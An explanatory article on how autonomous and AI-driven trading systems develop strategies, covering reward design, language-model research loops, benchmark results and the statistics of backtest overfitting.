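# Risk management for trading systems that develop their own strategies

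## From executing orders to deciding what to trade

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell financial assets. Many of these programs carry out decisions that people have already made. For example, a fund manager picks a share and an amount, and the program works out how to buy it cheaply. Other systems also decide what to trade, when, how much and at what risk, and some write and revise their own trading strategies. The operator is the firm or person who deploys such a system and supplies its capital, goal and settings. Operators may know what the system is for without knowing what it will do. Risk management for these systems consists of the tests, limits, approvals and legal duties meant to control losses and market abuse despite that uncertainty.

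### The parts of a trading decision

Every trade requires decisions about which asset to trade, whether to buy or sell, when to trade, how much to trade, how much risk to take, when to exit, and how to place the orders. An execution algorithm places the orders and has some latitude over timing. A strategy-developing system produces the rules or policy that determine the rest.

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares of a company by the close of trading, and the shares cost about $50. Buying them all at once would be expensive because only a limited number are for sale at each price. The order book, the exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, might show 300 shares for sale at $50.01, 500 at $50.02 and 1,000 at $50.05. A buyer who wants 1,000 shares immediately would take the 300, the 500 and 200 of the shares at $50.05, paying an average of $50.023. The cheapest remaining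 offer would then be $50.05. An order a hundred times that size would push the price much further.

So the fund hands the order to an algorithm that aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of the day's trades weighted by their size. If 10,000 shares change hands at $50 and 30,000 at $51, the VWAP is $50.75. To come close to it, the algorithm forecasts how the day's volume will be spread over the hours and plans to buy in proportion. If it expects 12% of the volume in the first half hour and 4% in a half hour around noon, it plans to buy 12,000 shares in the first and 4,000 in the second. Within each period, it picks the size, price and venue of each individual order.

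The person chose the asset, the direction, the amount and the deadline, and the program chose the schedule and the orders. The person's mistakes can lose far more money than the program's. If the shares fall 10% the following week, the decision to buy loses the fund $500,000. If a poor volume forecast makes the fund pay 5 cents a share more than the VWAP, that costs it $5,000, provided the software otherwise works as designed.

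Now suppose the fund gives the same $5 million to a system with the instruction to "earn a return with moderate risk".

| Part of the decision | Buy 100,000 shares at VWAP by the close | "Earn a return with moderate risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The person names the share | The system picks from everything the account can trade |
| Direction | The person says buy | The system may buy, or bet on a fall |
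| Timing | The person sets the deadline, the program the schedule | The system may hold for seconds or for years |
| Amount | The person says 100,000 shares | The system decides, with borrowed money if the account allows it |
| Risk | The person accepts the risk of owning this share | "Moderate", with no measure, limit or period |
| Exit | The person decides later | The system decides, or has no plan |
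| Placing orders | The program decides | The system decides |

The instruction also leaves out details that are not in the table. It does not give a period for the return or a benchmark, or say whether trading costs count. "Moderate risk" could refer to the usual swings from month to month or to the worst loss the fund could bear. A strategy that collects small premiums for insuring other investors against a crash can have small monthly swings for years and then lose much of its capital in a week. It would count as moderate risk by the first measure until the crash, but not by the second.

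Language models given the same instruction fill such gaps very differently. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, eight AI models each traded US technology shares with $10,000 for two weeks. In one round, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was quite willing to bet on falling ones, and Qwen was comfortable with heavy borrowing. Single two-week runs cannot separate a model's settled habits from chance, but in either case the prompt does not explain the ninefold difference in the number of trades.

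### Putting numbers on return and risk

An operator can make the instruction more precise by replacing its words with measures. The most common is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (such as the yield on short-term government debt) divided by the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how widely they vary around their average. If the risk-free rate is 3%, a strategy that returns 8% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of (8 − 3) / 10 = 0.5. A strategy that returns 13% with a standard deviation of 25% has a ratio of 0.4, so it earns more money but less for each unit of risk.

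Leverage is the size of a position divided by the capital that supports it. An investor who has $10,000, borrows $20,000 and buys $30,000 of shares has a leverage of 3. A 10% fall in the shares then loses the investor $3,000, or 30% of the capital, and a fall of one third loses all $10,000.

The Sharpe ratio reflects none of this. Suppose the operator of the 8% strategy borrows at 3% and doubles the position. The return becomes 2 × 8 − 3 = 13%, the standard deviation doubles to 20%, and the ratio is (13 − 3) / 20, still 0.5. The goal of a high Sharpe ratio therefore does not determine how much a system should bet, so the operator has to limit leverage separately.

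A portfolio can earn a good return without a good strategy, because a rising market lifts most portfolios. Beta measures a portfolio's exposure to the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1.2 tends to gain or lose 1.2% when the market rises or falls 1%. Alpha is the return that exposure to the market or other known risks does not explain. Suppose the market returns 10%, the risk-free rate is 3%, and a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 returns 12%. Its beta implies a return of 3 + 1.2 × (10 − 3) = 11.4%, so its alpha is only 0.6 percentage points, although it beat the market by 2 percentage points. An operator who asks a system only to beat the market will therefore, in good years, reward it for taking more market risk.

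### From fixed rules to agents

Several degrees of delegation lie between the VWAP order and the open-ended goal. Mean reversion is a trading idea that can illustrate them all. It is the expectation that a share that has dropped well below its recent average will climb back.

In a fixed-rule system, a person writes every rule the program follows. For example, the program might buy $1,000 of a share when it closes 5% below its 20-day average and sell when the price returns to the average. Which shares it buys depends on the market, but anyone who reads the rule can work out what the program will do.

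With fitted parameters, the person still chooses the form of the rule, but a program chooses the numbers. The program tests many combinations using a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data, and it might settle on 3.5% and 34 days. For each past day, the backtest should apply the rule using only prices known by then, record the resulting trades, and subtract their costs. If the simulated trades gained 0.5% on average before costs and each cost 0.2% in fees and price impact, the average net gain is 0.3%.

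No one writes the trading rule for a learned policy. A person chooses the inputs, the permitted actions and a reward function, which computes the numerical score that the system is trained to increase. Training then produces a mathematical function, often a neural network, that turns prices and current holdings into new positions. The resulting strategy may resemble a known one, such as mean reversion, or it may be one that traders have no name for.

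A system that generates strategies also comes up with the trading idea. The investment firm Man Group has described one such system, AlphaGPT, as a "digital three-person research team". Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* relays the firm's account that one component proposes hypotheses, another writes the code, and an evaluator applies statistical tests, risk checks and economic reasoning. Man Group says AlphaGPT produced dozens of viable concepts in minutes. With this kind of system, a person can still decide which results to fund.

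A machine can also make that decision. A trading agent uses a language model to read market information, places orders through software tools, and can take a strategy from idea to live trading. One example from Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, is mean reversion. A customer can have an agent backtest the strategy and then deploy it to buy "oversold" shares automatically and sell them when they recover.

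Learned policies, strategy generators and agents of this sort are all strategy-developing systems. Fitted parameters are a borderline case. A person can still read the fitted rule, but a program that searches through thousands of forms for the rule, as well as values for its parameters, does much the same work as a strategy generator.

Real systems also combine these degrees. Strategists at JPMorgan used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build eight agents that move money between stocks and bonds. The agents choose the mix within a framework the researchers fixed, which sorts market conditions into four types by growth and inflation. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests* reports that, in backtests covering the past two decades, the best agent beat a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year, with smaller swings. The bank's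 strategists warned against reading this as proof that AI can consistently beat markets, and said they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent".

### Autonomy and technique

How much a person delegates to software is separate from how sophisticated the software is. A neural network may only forecast volume for the VWAP algorithm above, while ordinary code splits, schedules and sends the order to market. This is the example of a limited use of AI in *AI in Trading*, a February 2026 review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a market-led body for wholesale trading. Conversely, a ten-line mean-reversion rule that trades with borrowed money while nobody watches is technically primitive but has a great deal of autonomy.

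FMSB concludes that the risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than from the AI technique. That seems right for the size of a possible loss, since a volume forecast can cause only limited damage whatever technique produces it. It is less convincing for checking a system, because FMSB concedes that with advanced techniques and loosely constrained goals, people may be unable to trace an output back to its inputs. It proposes checking the outputs instead. Even if nobody can explain a price forecast, anyone can compare it with the price that followed. A strategy is harder to check this way than a forecast, because its results take longer to arrive and depend heavily on luck.

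### Where adoption stands

FMSB sorts the uses of AI in wholesale markets into support tools, input modules and system logic. Support tools, such as software that turns a client's chat message into a trade ticket, typically do not face the market. Input modules supply forecasts of prices, volumes or liquidity to a larger trading system, and practitioners cite them most often. System logic ranges from routers that choose a trading venue or split a large order to bots that act on a person's behalf. FMSB treats investment strategies that AI runs by itself as a longer-term development. It also says that, to its knowledge, firms do not use generative AI directly in trading.

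The central finding of FMSB's review is that no AI model currently used in wholesale trading is fully autonomous. The models are parts of larger systems with independent controls, such as maximum order sizes, and human traders can intervene. This finding is based on conversations with FMSB's members, who have an interest in showing that their controls are sufficient, and the review includes no count of systems.

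The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because full autonomy here means operating without human supervision or intervention. A system that picked every trade itself would not be fully autonomous if a trader could stop it and a separate program capped its orders. FMSB says in the same review that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. It is therefore reporting that people can step in, even if machines make most of the decisions.

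Traders gave a similar account in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (20 November 2026). They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. But in *AI could shrink trader roles*, some senior markets staff consider whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager, and name hedging and bond markets among the likely places to start.

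Figures for AI use among fund managers vary widely because they measure different things. There is no agreed definition of AI use, and managers benefit from appearing advanced. In a February survey by the consultancy Mercer, cited in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, 55% of asset managers said that AI was part of the investment process in at least one of their strategies. Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* covers about 3,200 strategies and finds meaningful integration at fewer than 20 firms, most of them long-established quantitative managers. Morningstar also cites a 2025 analysis by the EU's securities regulator, in which only about 145 of 44,000 UCITS funds disclosed any use of AI, although nearly every manager claims to use it in some form.

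None of these figures shows how many funds let a system make the final decision, but at least one company says its fund does. Ai Funds launched an exchange-traded fund in the summer, and its chief executive, Tal Schwartz, says the fund's in-house agent makes the decisions rather than helping a portfolio manager make them. The Daily Upside's report relies on his statement, and he has a commercial interest in the fund.

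Retail customers have quickly gone further. In October 2025, *Agentic AI in Retail Investing*, by the law firm Debevoise, described some financial firms as only starting to test whether agents could research and select investments. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood opened its platform to agents that customers bring from elsewhere. The customer puts money into a separate account, and the agent can trade only with that money, at first only in shares. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood says the agent "can define strategies" from the customer's goals and may place orders without the customer's input on each one. It also says that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and that the customer bears all the risk of their orders.

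Other brokers are moving the same way. Webull has launched features for connecting agents to accounts, and the US head of the broker Moomoo expects agents to produce a significant share of its trading by the end of 2026, according to Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, a Swedish report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Moomoo has a commercial interest in that forecast. In Sweden, the bank Avanza presented a service at the end of August in which an algorithm picks individual shares within a strategy the client has chosen. In that service, a licensed firm runs the algorithm and owes duties to the client, who must invest at least one million kronor.

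Agent accounts still hold little money. Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 of them by early July, The Information reported. That is roughly one for every 400 of the company's 27.7 million customers. Most used the accounts to experiment, and some seemed to use them mainly for research. On the company's 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. Even if no customer had opened another agent account since July, the average balance would be only about $3,600.

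In September the company added agents to its own app, so customers no longer need outside software, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*. Robinhood's product page for these agents, *Put institutional power to work*, says customers accept or refuse each trade before it goes to market unless they switch approvals off. With approvals off, the account balance is the main limit left on what the agent can buy. The page also lists a function that lets an agent research and trade continuously as "coming soon".

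## How a system produces a trading strategy

A system given only a goal can develop a strategy in four main ways. It can search through formulas, learn from rewards, run a research loop in which a language model writes and tests strategies, or decide each trade directly from a prompt. The method determines what a person can check before the system trades with real money.

| Method | The operator supplies | The system decides | A reviewer can read |
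|---|---|---|---|
| Search over formulas | Market data, building blocks and a scoring rule | Which formulas to keep | The formulas |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulated market, permitted actions and a reward function | Which position to take in each situation | The reward function and the permitted actions, but no trading rule |
| Language-model research loop | A first idea, market data and a backtest program | The hypothesis, the formula and the code | All three, and the history of revisions |
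| Trade-by-trade agent | A prompt, tools and a data feed | Each trade as it comes | The prompt, the past trades and the model's explanations |

### Searching through formulas

Quantitative investors use the term alpha factor for a formula that scores shares by the return it predicts for them. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, a survey of automated methods, break such a formula into market data, mathematical operators and time windows. Mean reversion can serve as an example:

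score = 1 − (closing price ÷ 20-day average price)

A share that closes at $95 after averaging $100 scores 0.05, and one that closes at $104 scores −0.04. The program scores every share each day and buys those with the highest scores.

A search program generates a first batch of formulas, often at random. It backtests each one, keeps the best and alters them to make the next batch. Genetic programming, the classic version of this method, stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for the formula above, the division has two branches, one for the closing price and one for the 20-day average. A mutation changes one part of the tree, for example by replacing 20 days with 10 or the price with trading volume. A crossover cuts a branch from one formula and attaches it to another. Each candidate strategy that the search evaluates counts as one trial, so a search that tests 1,000 formulas in each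 of 50 rounds runs 50,000 trials.

The operator steers the search by choosing the scoring rule. One common choice is the rank information coefficient, the correlation between the formula's ranking of the shares and the ranking of their later returns. If a formula ranks four shares 1, 2, 3, 4 and their returns the next day rank 1, 3, 2, 4, the coefficient is 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Real markets are hard to predict, so researchers work with values of a few hundredths.

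A formula that predicts well can still lose money after trading costs. Yu and colleagues calculate the net return as the gross return minus the cost rate times turnover, the fraction of the portfolio that the strategy replaces. Suppose a formula earns 0.10% a day before costs, replaces half its portfolio daily, and pays 0.3% on what it replaces. Its net return is 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.05% a day. A search could select this formula unless it scores formulas on their return after costs.

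A formula's score also depends partly on luck. Yu and colleagues model the score as the formula's true usefulness plus an error. Selecting the highest scores therefore favors formulas with lucky errors, which inflates their backtest results.

Current systems keep this loop and mainly change how they generate candidates. Some build a formula one symbol at a time, and others have a language model write a whole formula. Many also keep a library of formulas instead of looking for a single best one. A new formula enters the library only if it scores well and behaves differently from those already in it. Two formulas that look different can pick the same shares, so comparing their text is not enough.

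A reviewer can read the resulting formula, recompute its scores and see which data it uses, but the search does not produce a reason why the formula should work. It might return the seven-day correlation between volume and the daily high, divided by last month's price range, only because that scored well. Without a reason, the reviewer has little besides past performance to judge whether the pattern will last.

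### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step, the system observes a state, which might consist of the last 60 days of prices, its current position and its cash. It then takes an action, such as putting 30% of its capital into a share, and receives a reward, such as the day's profit minus trading costs. The policy is the function that turns states into actions.

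Training changes the policy a little at a time. Suppose a share has dropped 5% below its average, and in this state the policy buys with 30% probability and otherwise waits. In one simulated run it buys, and the rewards over the following days add up to 1.2%, compared with an average of 0.2% from similar states. The training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the policy to make buying slightly more likely in such states. If the rewards had been below 0.2%, it would have made buying less likely. After many passes through past or simulated markets, the policy favours the actions that brought high rewards there.

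The operator chooses the inputs, permitted actions and reward. Training determines the rest of the strategy, including how long to hold a position and whether to add to a losing one. The finished policy may consist of millions of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. A reviewer can test the policy on invented situations, such as a 10% fall in one day, and see which positions it takes, but this only covers the situations that someone thought to try.

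Reinforcement learning can also produce formulas that a reviewer can read, if the actions are symbols instead of trades. *AlphaAgent* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AlphaGen, in which the learning program assembles formulas and is rewarded according to how well they predict returns when combined.

### How one number sets the risk

The reward function often includes a penalty for risk, and the size of that penalty can decide how much the system bets. A simple case has one risky asset and cash. Let w be the share of capital in the asset, μ its expected return above the risk-free rate, σ the standard deviation of its return, and λ (lambda) the operator's aversion to risk. The system maximises

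w·μ − (λ/2)·w²·σ²

The first part is the expected gain, which grows in proportion to the position. The second part is the penalty, which grows with the square of the position, so beyond some point a larger position adds more penalty than gain. At that point the derivative with respect to w is zero. This gives μ − λ·w·σ² = 0, and therefore

w = μ / (λσ²)

With μ = 5% and σ = 20%, a λ of 5 gives 0.05 / (5 × 0.04) = 0.25, or 25% of capital. Lower values of λ give larger positions:

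| λ | Position, as a share of capital | Expected return above the risk-free rate | Standard deviation | Loss of capital if the asset falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 125% | 6.25% | 25% | 50% |

In the last row, the system borrows an amount equal to a quarter of its capital, although nobody explicitly approved borrowing. A programmer may have set λ to 1 because it is a round number, without noticing that any value below 1.25 leads to leverage with these inputs. The Sharpe ratio would not reveal the leverage, since it is 0.25 in all three rows.

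The position also depends on the estimates of μ and σ. Suppose λ is 2 and a quiet period lowers the system's estimate of σ from 20% to 10%. The formula gives 0.05 / (2 × 0.01) = 2.5, so the position rises from 62.5% to 250% of capital without any change to the settings. If the market's volatility then returns to 20%, the system has four times the intended exposure.

A learning system does not solve this equation, but a reward of this form pushes its policy towards the same answer. Leaving out the penalty is the same as setting λ to zero. As long as the expected return is positive, every increase in the position then raises the reward, so training pushes the system towards the largest position it is allowed to take. A reward for profit also counts profit from any source, including price manipulation.

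### Letting a language model do the research

A language-model research loop starts with a reason for the trade, unlike a formula search. The model then revises the idea based on the backtest results and tests it again.

In AlphaAgent, Tang and colleagues divide the work among three agents. A human expert supplies the first market insight, which the idea agent turns into a hypothesis, for instance that a price rise on heavy volume tends to continue. The factor agent translates the hypothesis into a formula, using a fixed library of operators so that the code is less likely to break. The evaluation agent checks that the formula runs and backtests it, and the results guide the next round.

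Tang and colleagues argue that language models left to themselves rely on well-known signals that many investors already trade, and that such signals tend to lose their value. AlphaAgent therefore penalises complexity, measured by the formula's length and its number of adjustable parameters, and similarity to known formulas, measured by the largest branch that their trees share. It also penalises formulas that don't match their descriptions. For example, a formula described as capturing how easily a share trades gets a low mark if it contains no volume, price spread or order-book data.

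A language model gives that last mark, so the mark is only as good as the model's judgement. A high mark also shows only that the formula fits the hypothesis, which may itself be wrong. The loop's output is persuasive because the hypothesis, description, formula, working code and backtest all agree. After the first round, however, the model writes its hypotheses knowing what worked in the backtest, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the hypothesis had come before the results. The history of revisions shows how often that happened, so it is at least as useful to a reviewer as the final explanation.

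Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *QuantaAlpha* that noisy backtests can gradually steer revisions away from the original idea and towards chance correlations. Their system evolves complete research runs, from hypothesis to backtest, through mutation and crossover. In mutation, a language model identifies the step that most harmed a run, rewrites it and regenerates the steps that follow. Crossover combines good parts of several runs. In their experiments, removing mutation cut the annual return from 4.5% to 3.3%, a larger drop than removing crossover caused. The quality of the formulas began to decline after about 15 rounds of search.

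The returns these researchers report come from their own backtests and depend heavily on the set-up. Tang and colleagues report that AlphaAgent beat China's CSI 500 index by 11.0% a year and the US S&P 500 by 8.7% a year from 2021 to 2024, after costs. When Han and colleagues ran AlphaAgent on the larger companies of the CSI 300 from 2022 to 2025, it returned between −0.6% and 2.8% a year, depending on the language model it used. The two tests used different indices, periods and models, so the second does not refute the first, but it does show that an operator can assume little about a new market from one good backtest.

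Han and colleagues' own language-model system beat AlphaAgent and the other language-model systems in this comparison, returning 4.7% a year. They claim consistent gains over strong baselines, but in their results an older deep-learning model called TRA returned 6.8% with a smaller worst loss. Their system's predictions had a slightly higher linear correlation with returns than TRA's. Its advantage over TRA is that people can read its formulas.

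Even that advantage shrinks when the formulas are combined to choose a portfolio. For the final test, Han and colleagues fed about 150 formulas into LightGBM, a program that combines inputs through many decision trees. A reviewer can read each formula but cannot easily tell from them why the system bought a particular share on a particular day.

Other systems differ in how much of the research a person directs and how much the model learns. *AlphaRLM* (2026) cites examples from both ends of this range. In Alpha-GPT, an academic system distinct from Man Group's AlphaGPT, a person and a language model search for formulas interactively. AlphaAgentEvo, a 2026 successor to AlphaAgent from the same lead author, adds reinforcement learning. *AlphaPilot* (2026) also combines a language model with reinforcement learning. Its agent proposes formulas, queries an evaluation program and revises them,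 and training rewards the language model for doing this well. The output is still a formula, but the operator's choice of reward shapes what the model tends to propose.

*AlphaDiverse* (Wang, Wei et al., 2026) found that long research loops tend to return to a few economic ideas that have already succeeded. To counter this, it trains agents on both predictive quality and variety. An operator with a hundred formulas from one loop may therefore have only a handful of separate bets.

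### Deciding each trade from a prompt

An agent can also trade without writing a strategy first. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop of perceiving, remembering, reasoning and executing. On a given day, the agent might receive prices, news and its current holdings, and look up notes on its earlier trades. The language model reasons over this material and places an order. The result goes into the agent's memory, and the loop repeats the next day.

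The operator chooses the model and supplies the prompt, tools and data. The agent decides everything the prompt leaves open, and it can decide the same question differently each day. For example, if the prompt does not say when to sell a losing share, no exit rule exists until the agent sells such a share, and it need not do the same next time.

A reviewer can read the prompt, the log of past trades and the reasons the agent gave for them, but none of these is a rule for the next trade. The reasons may also be plausible explanations that the model composed but that did not drive its decisions. Xia and colleagues say that making explanations match execution requires verifiable inputs and structured decision logs. Reported test results also need careful reading. The survey includes 80 systems whose trades researchers had tested in a market or a simulation, and only 47 of them came with explicit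 trading costs.

A backtest of such an agent is also harder to interpret than a backtest of code, because it records what the model did on one run through the past, and the model may act differently on the next. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this difference can be by having six language models trade bitcoin through 2025. Once a day, each model received recent prices and common technical indicators and answered buy, hold or sell. Buying put all the available money into bitcoin, and selling moved everything back to cash. The experiment ignored trading costs.

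The experiment ran each model five times with the same inputs, and was repeated at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable word and give the same answer each time. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware, or differences in how a model routes its computation, can change a word. That can change a trade, and with it the agent's position on the following days.

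At temperature zero, the five runs of Gemini 3 Pro disagreed on 95.7% of days. One run lost nearly half its money while others roughly broke even. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, but its runs disagreed on 39.9% of days, and their returns ranged from about +5% to −20%. Returns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from about +10% to −30%.

These disagreement rates are hard to interpret. Two runs of GPT-5.2 agreed on 88% of days on average, but the model chose to hold on about 80% of days. Two unrelated traders who each hold 80% of the time, and otherwise buy or sell equally often, would agree on 66% of days by chance. But some disagreements had no effect, because an agent that is already fully invested changes nothing by buying again. The paper also gives two inconsistent figures for Gemini 3 Pro's average agreement. The spread of returns is clearer evidence, and it is wide for every model.

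Five runs on one asset in one year cannot show how unstable these models are in general, and their developers have since released newer versions. Even so, a successful trial run of a trade-by-trade agent shows only one of many sequences of trades the agent could have made, and the operator's approval does not determine which sequence it will follow with real money.

### What happens when models write the strategy down

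Zhang and colleagues propose having the language model write strategy code instead of choosing trades. The model may write different code each time, but a finished program makes the same trades whenever it receives the same data. An operator can then test the program that will run.

Their main experiment gave the same six models 903 requests for strategies, 633 from real sources such as brokers' research reports and 270 that a language model generated at three levels of detail. The most detailed of the generated requests stated every rule, the next left out numbers such as how many days to average over, and the least detailed gave only an investment goal. The models produced 35,190 programs, which Zhang and colleagues backtested on two cryptocurrencies and five US technology and car shares from 2021 to the start of 2026. Each program could invest fully in the asset or hold cash, and each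 trade cost 0.1%.

More than 96% of the programs written for the real-world requests ran successfully. Performance varied far less between repeated runs of one request than between different requests. Changing the temperature moved the models' overall Sharpe ratios by less than 0.008, though it moved some results at a single level by almost 0.03.

The differences between models grew as the instructions became vaguer. These are the lowest and highest averages among the six models at temperature zero:

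| What the request specified | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule | 0.53 to 0.56 | 21.5% to 22.6% |
| The rules without some numbers | 0.37 to 0.60 | 12.9% to 23.4% |
| Only a goal | 0.33 to 0.73 | 14.0% to 33.4% |

When the models were given complete rules, it hardly mattered which one wrote the code, but when they were given only a goal, the strategies from Gemini 3 Pro had more than twice the volatility of those from Grok 4.1 Fast. In the example above, position size is inversely proportional to λ, so this gap corresponds to one operator's λ being 2.4 times another's, although no operator had set λ here. Choosing a language model amounted to choosing a level of risk, even though these programs could neither borrow nor vary the size of their positions.

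Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest Sharpe ratio at the third level, but the experiment cannot establish whether it designs better strategies. Several of the assets rose strongly over the test period, which favoured programs that stayed invested, and the models' training data probably covered those rises. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as controlled measures of strategy design, not estimates of what the strategies would earn in deployment.

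### How well models do the whole research job

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) set a more demanding task. Each model received records of prices, orders and trades for 3,042 Chinese shares. It had to decide what to measure, write a program that scored the shares each day, and improve the program using results from 2022 and 2023. It could test at most five versions before submitting one, which the benchmark froze and ran on data from 2024 that the program had never used.

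The benchmark's target portfolio held the 75 highest-scoring shares in equal amounts. The simulation charged trading costs and estimated how far each order would move the price. Benchmark scores run from 0 to 100 and depend mostly on the return compared with the market, with 70% of the weight on 2024. The exact formula for the 2024 part is unpublished, so the returns are easier to interpret than the scores.

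Qian and colleagues tested nine models at every available level of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it answers), for a total of 38 combinations. The equal-weight market rose 17.1% in 2024, before costs.

| Model | Best score | 2024 return of the best-scoring version | 2024 returns across effort levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.3 | 10.7% | −0.9% to 11.2% |
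| GPT-6 Sol | 51.1 | 8.6% | −2.5% to 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.6 | 8.4% | −4.6% to 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3 | 4.4% | −29.4% to 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.0 | −2.9% | −19.1% to −2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.9 | −12.2% | −12.2% to −0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.9 | −7.8% | −8.6% to −7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.3 | −8.5% | −25.6% to −8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36.5 | −5.7% | −24.1% to −5.7% |

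Only 13 of the 38 combinations made money. According to the paper's abstract, no model beat the market, but in its detailed results GPT-6 Sol at medium effort did, by 1.4 percentage points. This single success could easily be luck, because each combination ran only once and the same model returned −2.5% at high effort. More effort did not reliably help, and six of the nine models scored best below their highest effort setting.

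Part of the shortfall came from idle cash. In 35 of the 38 runs, the strategies had on average only 34% to 48% of their money in shares. Investing 45% of the money in the whole market would have earned nearly 8% before costs, so idle cash explains why many strategies trailed the market but not why most of them lost money.

The models also had trouble turning predictions into profit. Most ranked the shares somewhat better than chance, but the portfolio held only the top of each ranking. For six of the nine models, shares in the second or third tenth of the ranking earned more than those in the first. Across all 38 runs, the rank information coefficient was almost uncorrelated with the return (0.09). An operator who lets a system search for formulas with a high coefficient may therefore get a strategy that trades poorly even though it ranks shares well.

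The first three versions of GPT-6 Astra's best program had no rule for staying out of the market. After the feedback showed losses of 12.2% in 2022 and 13.6% in 2023, the model added a rule to buy only when the median share has risen over both the past five and the past twenty trading days. In 2024, the program held cash on 75% of days, so it avoided almost all of the market's fall early in the year but missed most of the recovery. Anyone who reads the code can find this rule, predict that the program will lag in a sudden rebound, and decide whether that is acceptable. The rule may be sensible caution or may only fit the two losing years in its feedback.

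To measure the effect of feedback, Qian and colleagues also had each model write a strategy without it. With each model at its best setting, feedback raised the average score from 36.5 to 43.6, but it raised the 2024 return for only four of the nine models. Scores improved by 10.4 points on the research years and by 5.7 on 2024, which suggests that some of what the models learned applied only to the research years.

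The models were all current in 2026, so their training text may well describe what Chinese shares did in 2024. The benchmark kept the 2024 data out of the research process but could not remove any such knowledge from the models. If this knowledge had any effect, it probably made the results look better than they would for a year not covered by their training text.

Kepler-1 has the highest score on the public leaderboard, 77.6, and nearly doubled its starting capital in 2024. It is a proprietary strategy from Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark, so its result needs independent confirmation before it can serve as a standard for the language models.

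## Testing a strategy chosen from many

A system that searches for strategies runs many backtests and gives its operator the best one. This selection favours lucky strategies, so the best backtest can look excellent even when none of the strategies has any skill and the simulation contains no mistakes.

*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) uses made-up prices to show that the best of many rules can look profitable by chance. The paper's program draws each day's price change at random, so no rule can predict the next one. It then tries every combination of entry day, direction, holding period and stop-loss (the loss at which a strategy closes its position), which comes to about 20,000 rules in the paper's example. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices the program searched and −0.18 on a second set of random prices.

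Automated searches make this problem worse because they run more trials. A researcher who codes each idea by hand might test a few dozen, while a formula search can test 50,000. The operator may also see only the selected strategy and never learn how many others were tested.

The usual safeguard is to test on data held out from the search, which works well for one strategy tested once. But suppose a strategy without skill has a 5% chance of passing the held-out test, and the system submits 20 such strategies one after another. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeated testing makes the held-out data part of the search. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) concludes that holding data back tends to be unreliable for investment backtests.

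### How well the luckiest trial does

If only luck separates the candidates, the best score depends on how many there are and how widely their Sharpe ratios vary. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use an approximation for the expected value of the best:

expected best ≈ s × [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

N is the number of independent trials, and s is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. The constants are γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability p.

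For ten trials, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.963) is 1.79, so the bracket equals 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. If s is 0.5, the expected best Sharpe ratio is 0.79.

An s of 0.5 is realistic. When a strategy has no skill, its measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √years, so luck alone produces a spread of 0.5 in four years of data. With more data, luck evens out and the expected best falls. The last column shows how much data it takes to bring it down to 1:

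| Trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio if s = 0.5 | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 10.6 |
| 50,000 | 2.12 | 18.0 |

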